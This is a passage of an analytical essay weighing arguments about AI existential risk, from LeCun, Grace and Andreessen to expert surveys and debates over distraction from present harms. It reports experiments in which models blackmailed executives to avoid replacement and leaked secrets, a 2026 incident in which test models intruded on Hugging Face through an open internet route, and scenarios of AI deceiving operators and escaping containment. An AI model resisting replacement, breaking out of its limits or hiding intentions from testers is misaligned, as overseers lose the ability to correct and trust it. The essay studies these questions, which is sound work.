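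LeCun expected superintelligence to emerge gradually through a series of slightly smarter systems, starting with one about as smart as a cat, and expected engineers to add guardrails at each stage. He compared this to the turbojet, which became safe through decades of refinement rather than through a general theory of safety. He also argued that many organisations would build AI, so good systems could fight rogue ones, and that a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He expected advances to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

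Koçak and colleagues compared this chain with that of Roman Yampolskiy, who told the same podcast that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They found seven disagreements, three of which did not depend on any other. The two men disagreed over whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance.

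Gradual development helps only if the dangers of each stage become clear before the next stage arrives. Development also hasn't followed the order LeCun had in mind. AI systems were writing professional software well before any robot could match a cat's agility, so people can't count on meeting a weak version of every dangerous ability first. The turbojet comparison is better evidence for the general method of learning from failures, but engineers could learn from a failed engine because the rest of the world survived the failure.

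People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies, but if a failure to find one in time had caused human extinction, nobody would be around to record it. The historical record is therefore a good reason to expect defences against fraud, spam and most other harms that people can recover from, but much weaker evidence that humanity would avoid extinction.

The rapid spread of advances makes it harder for one company or country to dominate everyone else, but it also gives more people access to dangerous abilities. Bengio made a related point in 2019, when he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity.

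LeCun said that "objective-driven" AI could include explicit guardrails, such as an instruction to obey humans, but that large language models cannot be controlled this way. The agents that companies sell in 2026 are built mainly on large language models. If he was right about this difference, this part of his argument offers no reassurance about those agents.

### How goal-directed will AI systems be?

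The stronger objections to Russell don't depend on evolution. Grace argued in 2022 that "goal-directed" has more than one meaning, and that the danger follows from only one of them.

In the strict sense, a goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. It therefore has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. This can cause conflict even between compatible goals. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would become rivals if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

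In a looser sense, a system is goal-directed if it tends to bring about some result in many situations, without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents. An ordinary thermostat is a very simple one. At the other extreme, Grace imagines a thermostat that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. People are somewhere in between, and Grace thinks many useful machines could be less strictly goal-directed than people. A system made of a huge number of if-then reflexes might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more consistent.

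Grace then asks which kind of system customers would pay for. They want one that can take a goal and work out the steps, which favours more goal-directed AI. But if a maximiser does damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, customers will run into small disasters long before a large one and will prefer a less goal-directed system. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. The market would still probably produce more goal-directed AI than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people who aren't customers.

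Another gap is that nobody knows how strongly market demand, training and the supposed tendency of agents to become more consistent might push systems towards maximising, or how goal-directed a system has to be before it causes a disaster. A system that cares only about this week's task also has little reason to take over the world, just as someone whose main concern is winning a timed chess game won't spend the game saving money for chess lessons. Grace finds it unclear whether training for short tasks would produce very long-term goals.

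Grace also doubts that a somewhat superhuman system could seize control if it tried. Humans owe their power mostly to accumulated, shared knowledge. A genius in the Stone Age might have needed all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. This is a good argument against the idea that a lone machine could outwit the world soon after passing human level. It is weaker against many cooperating systems, and Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

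Grace presented these as gaps that someone might be able to fill, and described what the world would look like if each one mattered. In one description, demand is mostly for systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Demand has since shifted toward agents that pursue a task for hours. In another description, which has held up better, AI systems plan and forecast for a company such as Walmart without trying to control everything that might affect its profits. Most commercial agents in 2026 fit that description. They pursue goals within limits, while Russell's argument is strongest for systems without limits.

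Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, makes a broader objection in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Its subtitle calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". According to Georgia Tech's account of the paper, Mueller found that people can't agree on what AGI means, and concluded that society shapes how far AI can go. He thinks computer scientists concentrate on how AI works and are poor at placing it in a social and historical context. He also thinks that what policymakers should do depends on the particular application.

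The complaint about definitions is fair, since a law can't easily regulate something nobody can define. But Russell's coffee robot isn't generally intelligent, so his argument doesn't need the concept of general intelligence. Mueller is also right that lawmakers, owners and customers decide what an AI system has access to. But they have to use that power in time to keep people safe, and Facebook's choice of objectives shows that they may use it only after the damage is visible.

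### What AI experts know and believe

It would help to know how many specialists share Zador and LeCun's view. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded. Of the 111 experts in the sample, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

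The survey's abstract reports that 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure covers only those who knew the concept well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. More of the experts had heard of the idea than the abstract suggests, but most could not have studied the argument and then rejected it.

Field also asked the experts to rate their agreement with statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements are relevant to whether machines would seek control and whether people could stop them.

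| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
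| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The three groups gave similar answers about whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge, but differed much more on whether people can always turn AI off. The safety group was small and came mostly from one fellowship programme, so its averages are rough. Even so, the pattern suggests that many experts worry less about AI because they expect people to stay in control, rather than because they accept the no-drive argument.

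Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. Among experts familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AI would be a mere tool, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing the concept and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

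In a small experiment within the survey, each expert read one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. Reading one short passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

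### Experiments on models with a goal to protect

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that put real language models in a position similar to that of Russell's hypothetical robot. The models worked as agents inside fictional companies, with an assigned goal and access to company email. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left the model no harmless way to achieve its goal.

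Many models threatened to expose the affair. VentureBeat reports that leading models from several companies used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both a conflict with their goal and a threat of replacement. In other scenarios, models leaked sensitive defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic concluded that existing safety training did not reliably prevent this behaviour.

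These results are hard to reconcile with the no-drive argument, since the models had not evolved yet still acted to avoid replacement. The results also count against one version of Grace's objection. A system made only of reflexes should not find an unusual way to reach its goal when the usual ways are blocked, and these models did. However, that way was easy to find because the researchers had put the compromising emails where the model would read them.

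The experiments don't settle why the models did it. One explanation, Russell's, is that a model with a goal works out that it can't achieve the goal if someone replaces it. Another is that the models were imitating human writing. In a story about a threatened employee who discovers the boss's secret, the obvious next scene is blackmail, and a model trained on human writing may produce it. The difference matters for predicting behaviour elsewhere. Imitation should be most common in situations that resemble a thriller, while reasoning from a goal could also appear in dull settings that don't resemble a familiar story.

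Critics object that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic's own account supports them on the facts. It says that models preferred ethical methods when these were available, and that the company knew of no cases of this kind in real use. So a blackmail rate of 96% doesn't mean that a model in an office would blackmail anyone 96% of the time. The rate of harm in real use has two parts:

rate of harm = chance that a task puts the model in such a position × chance that the model then does harm

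The experiments estimate only the second part, which is how often a model does harm once it is trapped in this way. The first part, how often a task traps a model, is probably tiny, but models handle an enormous number of tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in a million traps a model and that the model does harm in 80% of those cases. A service that handles 100 million tasks a day would then produce 80 harmful acts a day. If only one task in a trillion trapped a model, the same service would produce about one harmful act every 34 years. The objection is therefore about how often tasks trap models, which nobody has measured and these experiments can't measure.

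Models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which could also distort the results in either direction. A model might behave worse because it is playing along with an obvious fiction, or better because it expects to be watched.

The blackmail rates come from tests of models available by mid-2025, and newer models may do much better or worse. A low score on the same fictional scenarios would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because the scenarios are public and developers can train their models to pass them. Newer models have also caused trouble at a real company. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing intruded on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

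### Would people notice and intervene?

Someone who accepts that a machine might resist control can still expect people to stop it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, responded to the idea that AI could cause human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to turn the computers off. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote "don't build one" in response to the threat of an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer.

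Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" and reconstruct it as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after development had passed several checkpoints.
2. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

They list five checkpoints at which people decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give AI access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut down a system that becomes threatening. Some of these come from a 2023 essay by Blake Richards and co-authors, who argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips. They thought this dependence would last until machines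 ran the entire economy, which was a long way off.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints fail. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. Power grids and banks could also come to depend on it so heavily that turning it off would do serious damage.

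This reply is convincing about a true superintelligence, because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. It is much less convincing about systems that exist now or may exist soon, because people can shut down a system that makes mistakes, lacks money and needs a particular data centre to run. So the checkpoints argument is strongest for the less capable systems that will come first, and LeCun's gradualism is meant to make sure people learn from them.

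Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system and then agree not to build it. Recognising one is difficult because AI models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement is also difficult. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause the development of their most powerful systems for six months, no leading laboratory did. Schmidt also became less confident, and in 2023 he called AI an existential risk, although he was thinking mainly of people misusing it.

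The argument also overlooks that a chance to intervene helps only if people notice the problem, agree on what to do and act before it is too late. Five checkpoints may offer less protection than they seem to, because they can fail for the same reason. If a system hides what it is doing, or nobody is looking, people may pass several checkpoints without knowing they had a decision to make.

In one real case, the Hugging Face incident, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. It was detected on 19 July, six days after it ended, and publicly disclosed on 21 July.

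On a favourable reading, Schmidt was right. People noticed, the models did not permanently escape human control, and the public learned of the incident ten days after it began. The two days between detection and disclosure are short by the standards of computer security. An organisation that discloses a failure also gives others a chance to fix the same weakness, as the engineers did in LeCun's turbojet example.

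On a less favourable reading, the dates show that noticing isn't enough. Detection came eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended, too late to prevent anything the models did in those three days. The models were also being tested at the time, which is when a developer should be watching most closely and when the checkpoints argument most depends on people being alert. A model in ordinary use, with thousands of copies running for customers who have no security staff, might well go unnoticed for longer.

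The incident is weak evidence about motives. A system that breaks a rule to complete a task may not be seeking power, and we can't tell from the dates what these models were pursuing. The incident is better evidence about response times, although one case can't establish how long detection usually takes. A six-day delay is tolerable when people can repair the damage afterwards. Yampolskiy's objection to LeCun concerned failures that people can't repair, which they would have to notice while they could still switch the system off.

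## Nature's 2023 editorial and the argument that distant risks distract from present harms

Some critics object more to the amount of talk about AI becoming dangerous than to the idea itself. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A month earlier, leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

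The editors had two main complaints, according to Swoboda and colleagues. The first was that doomsday talk feeds an AI race between nations, which brings technology companies investment, weakens calls to regulate them, and makes a war with AI-powered weapons more likely. The second was that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru was harsher the same month, calling the extinction story a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. In April 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País that such talk "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

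Mitchell also thought extinction very unlikely, but one can object to the focus on it without sharing that view. A 2025 essay from the think tank Brookings welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris, arguing that other AI risks were more urgent, but still urged them to understand the existential threat. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change already met both conditions.

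Calling attention to the distant danger a distraction assumes that the danger deserves less attention than it gets, though, so the argument depends partly on how serious the danger is. The philosopher Huw Price attacked the editorial on this point in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price took that as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could end humanity. He wrote that Nature's editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain. This is a good reason to give the danger some attention, but it doesn't settle how much, or whether talking about the danger does harm in the meantime.

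### From talk to distraction

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in three steps:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
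2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That is a reason to check their objections closely. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of distant risks caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

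Funding for generative AI did rise in 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. They add that more money could also pay for work on present harms. The editors therefore hadn't proved their claim, though it could still be true.

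Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and charities also signed the 2023 statement. Executives were prominent in debates about tobacco and energy too, where they usually played risks down, so their prominence in the AI debate probably comes from money and power they already had. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can draw attention away from present harms, but they think companies would lobby for it anyway.

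Their evidence on the third effect, companies steering discussion towards the future, is thinner. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's contracts stopped staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. These examples show one company reacting to public embarrassment and another discouraging talk of risk, but they aren't evidence of what companies say to legislators. A stronger point is that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

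On the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues cite California's laws against deepfakes and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite the California governor's 2024 veto of a bill on catastrophic risk. That example is now out of date, because the state passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, a year later. But SB 53 didn't replace the deepfake laws California already had.

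Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second step, because attention to AI isn't a fixed quantity and worry about one risk can increase interest in others. They allow for some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may reduce discrimination without making extinction less likely.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Blake Richards and co-authors, gives a simpler version of the argument, that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding where to direct it. If that is right, talk of extinction could crowd out present harms even if it had none of the four effects. But it could also crowd out subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more interested in AI's present harms, and only evidence can show which happens.

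### Experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

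Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

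The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
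| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. The one sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The fall did not recur in the third and largest experiment, whose published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true fall that large is unlikely. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

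*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, reads too much into the experiments when it cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also give every harm a ten, whereas a legislator with one free afternoon, an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

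### Newspapers, laws and grants

Extinction doesn't appear to have dominated press coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) raised societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9% raised legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7.2% raised existential risks. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the articles and often disagreed with the human coders about the category, but the gap between existential risks and the other two categories is too wide for that to matter much.

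Lawmakers' documents show a similar pattern. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
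| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Privacy appears nearly five times as often as AI pursuing its own goals. Some present harms get little attention, notably damage to the environment and to the quality of jobs. But so few documents mention AI pursuing its own goals that the topic can hardly have displaced these harms. Hung and colleagues suggest the reason is that questions about who gains and who loses are hard to agree on.

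These figures count documents, not the hours legislators spent on them, and many of the bills never became law. They also leave out general laws on fraud or privacy that cover AI without naming it. Neither study can show what journalists and legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

There is less evidence about research money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a major funder of groups that work on present harms, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, just after the burst of public concern about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. This increase is the opposite of what the argument predicts, though one funder's grants prove little. Competition for money is plausible because the two research communities are largely separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025)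 found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. Nobody seems to have measured whether one community's funding comes at the other's expense. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found considerable overlap between the two communities' concerns but did not analyse funding.

The argument works best for events with a fixed timetable. The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 concentrated on existential risk, and time spent on loss of control was not available for discrimination. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice because global dangers suit an international meeting, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. That may justify the agenda, but it implies that the summit had to choose between topics.

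### The argument from human frailty

A neighbouring argument holds that people are the problem rather than AI. People misuse it, trust it too much, or give it careless instructions. The Noema essay contends that AI is more likely to kill millions of people if it is flawed and not very intelligent than if it is superintelligent, for example because someone has connected it to nuclear weapons. Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out as follows:

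1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. If so, reducing those failings reduces the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If reducing them lowers the risk and is worth doing anyway, scenarios of an AI takeover need few resources of their own.
5. So takeover scenarios need few resources of their own.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. Several research groups could each publish a harmless result, and the combination could turn out to be dangerous even if no group was reckless. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate, or to check how results combine, is also a human failing. But by that reasoning every accident with any technology comes from human failings, since people built the technology. The premise is then trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

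To make the argument useful again, its defenders have to name particular failings. This is a problem for the fourth step, because finding out which failings would let an AI system escape control may require studying how it could escape. Swoboda and colleagues add that some failings may be incurable. Experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong, which is worrying if safety depends on good human judgement.

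The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows both the strength and the limits of the argument. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) reports Mitchell's view that OpenAI was at fault. Its engineers had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have shut the model down at any time if they had been watching. Ball complains that reports of a model "gone rogue" deflect blame from the company.

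That is a real harm from the way people talk about AI, and neither the headline experiments nor the counts of articles and laws measure it. A developer can also learn from Mitchell's account how the model got out and exactly what to repair, but not why the model used that route against its instructions. The developer needs to know that too before giving a similar model more access.

### Gary Marcus and the five-year claim

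Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues reported in November 2025 that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs or mental health. Ten months later, extinction became a major news story after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years. The headline experiments and the press study were done before this surge in coverage, so their results don't rule out that it crowded out other subjects.

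The AI critic Gary Marcus replied on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), telling readers not to worry about that scenario. He wrote that machines are not trying to take over and are not superintelligent yet, though they presumably will be one day. He added that even a superintelligence with a motive would need a way to kill every person, and that he had never seen anyone explain this step convincingly. A common answer is that nobody can predict the moves of a far stronger chess player, only that the player will win. But the chess comparison only supports the claim that people could lose control to a machine, not that all eight billion would die. Marcus's objection is therefore a good one against a forecast of extinction by 2031, but it has little force against warnings of smaller catastrophes, or of a permanent loss of control that leaves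 people alive.

Marcus is not complacent about AI. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) notes that he did not sign the statement on extinction two months later. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account of the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic "disconcerting (and plausible)".

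Marcus's main complaint is that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each new alarm. He had argued earlier, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that people who announced that human-level AI was imminent gave the companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they had to have the technology, while cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography got too little attention.

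Marcus offers little evidence that the alarms brought in the money. Investors had a more obvious motive, since revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing even faster than superforecasters had expected. The charge that alarmists oversold AI is also weaker now. In the summer of 2025 Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists at anything except menial work, and 15 months later an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He may still be right about governments, because officials who hear that a technology could decide the fate of the world may well want to own it rather than restrain it. Surveys of the public can't show whether officials react this way.

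Cybercrime, the first item on Marcus's list of neglected problems, is also one of the main dangers in the warnings about misuse. Work on it addresses the concerns of both sides, as do security tests before release and rules for reporting accidents. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in August 2023 that tackling AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Legislators can act on problems like these without deciding which side is right about the distant future.

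## Marc Andreessen in 2023 and the presentation of risk as progress

Marcus thinks that talk of doom made AI companies richer, while the investor Marc Andreessen feared it would lead governments to cripple them. Andreessen helped write the first widely used web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. On 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on a16z's website. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

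Andreessen addressed five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse, and help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four and accepted the fifth. In October he extended his argument to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023).

Both texts mix arguments, whose premises a reader can check, with framings, which are descriptions that make one conclusion feel natural before anyone has argued for it. Calling a safety rule "deceleration" is an example of a framing. Framings aren't necessarily dishonest, and most contain a factual claim that someone could test.

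### Can anyone test the danger?

Andreessen's main scientific complaint was that nobody can test the claim that AI will destroy humanity. What would falsify it, he asked, and how would anyone know that a danger zone was near? He made the same complaint that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and Koçak and colleagues broke his reasoning there into ten premises. In shortened form:

1. Arguments that AI will destroy humanity contain no testable hypothesis or predictive model.
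2. Claims without these are religious speculation rather than science.
3. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and this is an extraordinary claim.
4. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine a machine that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.
5. A self-contradictory argument can't be sound science.
6. So the fears are unfounded speculation.

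Andreessen stated only four of the ten premises, and the language models in the study inferred the other six. One inferred premise is that extinction by AI is an extraordinary claim, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it is.

Koçak and colleagues compared this chain with Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasoning on the same podcast. Yudkowsky described a critical moment at which a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get around security. He said developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, so a system that could find security flaws could escape. He said it could then improve itself on less closely controlled computers until it was smart enough to kill everyone. The researchers found two root disagreements, over whether such warnings are testable and whether they contradict themselves.

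Nobody could learn much from a test of Yudkowsky's last step, because a positive result would mean everyone was dead. But the earlier steps involve abilities that testers can measure in existing models, such as deceiving people and finding security flaws. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 was an unplanned test of one of them. OpenAI's engineers had left a route to the internet open, and the models used it. No event so far has confirmed the later steps, in which a system improves itself unobserved. A safety report like Google's on Gemini 4 Argon is an attempt to answer Andreessen's question about the danger zone.

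He was right that a warning must also be able to fail. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a pessimist could treat bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. They expect a dangerous model to pass a certain safety test 60% of the time, by hiding its intentions, and a safe model to pass 90% of the time. If the model passes:

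P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

A pass should therefore lower the estimate a little, and a failure would raise it to 50%. Anyone whose estimate does not fall below 20% after a pass holds the kind of belief Andreessen complained about.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the charge more carefully, against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. It reasonably calls a theory of how AI systems learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if the theory predicts only what future superintelligences will do and nothing about the systems that come before them. According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to an empirical argument in an online appendix with six lines of evidence, such as the blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This evidence is about existing systems, so it goes some way towards meeting the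 essay's standard. But Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that AI systems steer in "alien directions", and blackmail is very human behaviour that a model might show merely by imitating its training text.

Andreessen's own forecast about work has a similar weakness, because he never said how much unemployment, lasting how long, would show it was wrong. He wrote that technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will. If AI replaced all human labour, he argued, prices would collapse, people would have more to spend, and new industries would hire them. If AI took those jobs as well, the cycle would repeat. So far, AI has had no large effect on total employment, which is consistent with his forecast.

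### Brilliant and blindly obedient

Andreessen made the self-contradiction charge in the interview, not in either essay. The charge works well against one old story, in which a superintelligent machine is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. A machine clever enough to do that would surely understand that nobody wanted it. Today's language models usually interpret requests as the user intended, so the fear of a machine that takes instructions too literally has become less convincing.

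But knowing what people want doesn't mean caring about it. A con artist understands a victim's hopes and exploits them. Similarly, a system could learn exactly what its developers intended while training gave it a tendency to do something else. In this version of the warning, the machine isn't blindly obedient, so there is no contradiction.

A machine can also be brilliant in one respect and foolish in another without contradiction. In September 2026 AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and two months later METR's staff found that none of the AI-designed tests they examined were useful. Such unevenness might well stop a system from taking over the world, but that only affects how likely a takeover is, and Andreessen claimed that the idea made no sense.

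In the June essay Andreessen relied on a simpler argument, that AI has no goals because it isn't alive and will no more come to life "than your toaster will". Zador and LeCun had made this no-drive argument in 2019, and like them he pointed out that evolution had not shaped AI to fight for survival. He also wrote that people own and control AI like any other technology. A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that it was obviously false that people completely control any system they build, and that a hacker like Andreessen should know this. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, complains that Andreessen addressed the danger itself only in the toaster passage and spent the rest psychoanalysing people who worry about it. That is a little unfair, because he also asked for a testable hypothesis.

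### The danger Andreessen accepts

Andreessen had no doubt that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he proposed two remedies. The first was to enforce existing laws, since every proposed bad use of AI he knew of was already a crime. The second was to use AI for defence, such as in computer security and protection against biological attacks.

The second remedy is a good one. The competition agent that Bengio and colleagues described was doing this kind of work when it found most of the vulnerabilities in real software. The first is weaker. The threat of prison may deter a bank robber, but it won't deter a hacker employed by a foreign government or someone willing to die in an attack. Laws against hacking are also written for people who choose to break in, so it is much less clear whom to punish when a company's models intrude on someone else's computers during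 a test.

Andreessen mentioned creating a biological weapon as one of the crimes that laws already cover. So his confidence that AI will not destroy the world depends partly on defenders keeping up with attackers. That is a forecast about two technologies, and it doesn't follow from the fact that software isn't alive.

### Delay as a form of killing

In the manifesto Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If an AI system could have prevented certain deaths and someone prevented the system from existing, he called those deaths "a form of murder". His argument has four steps:

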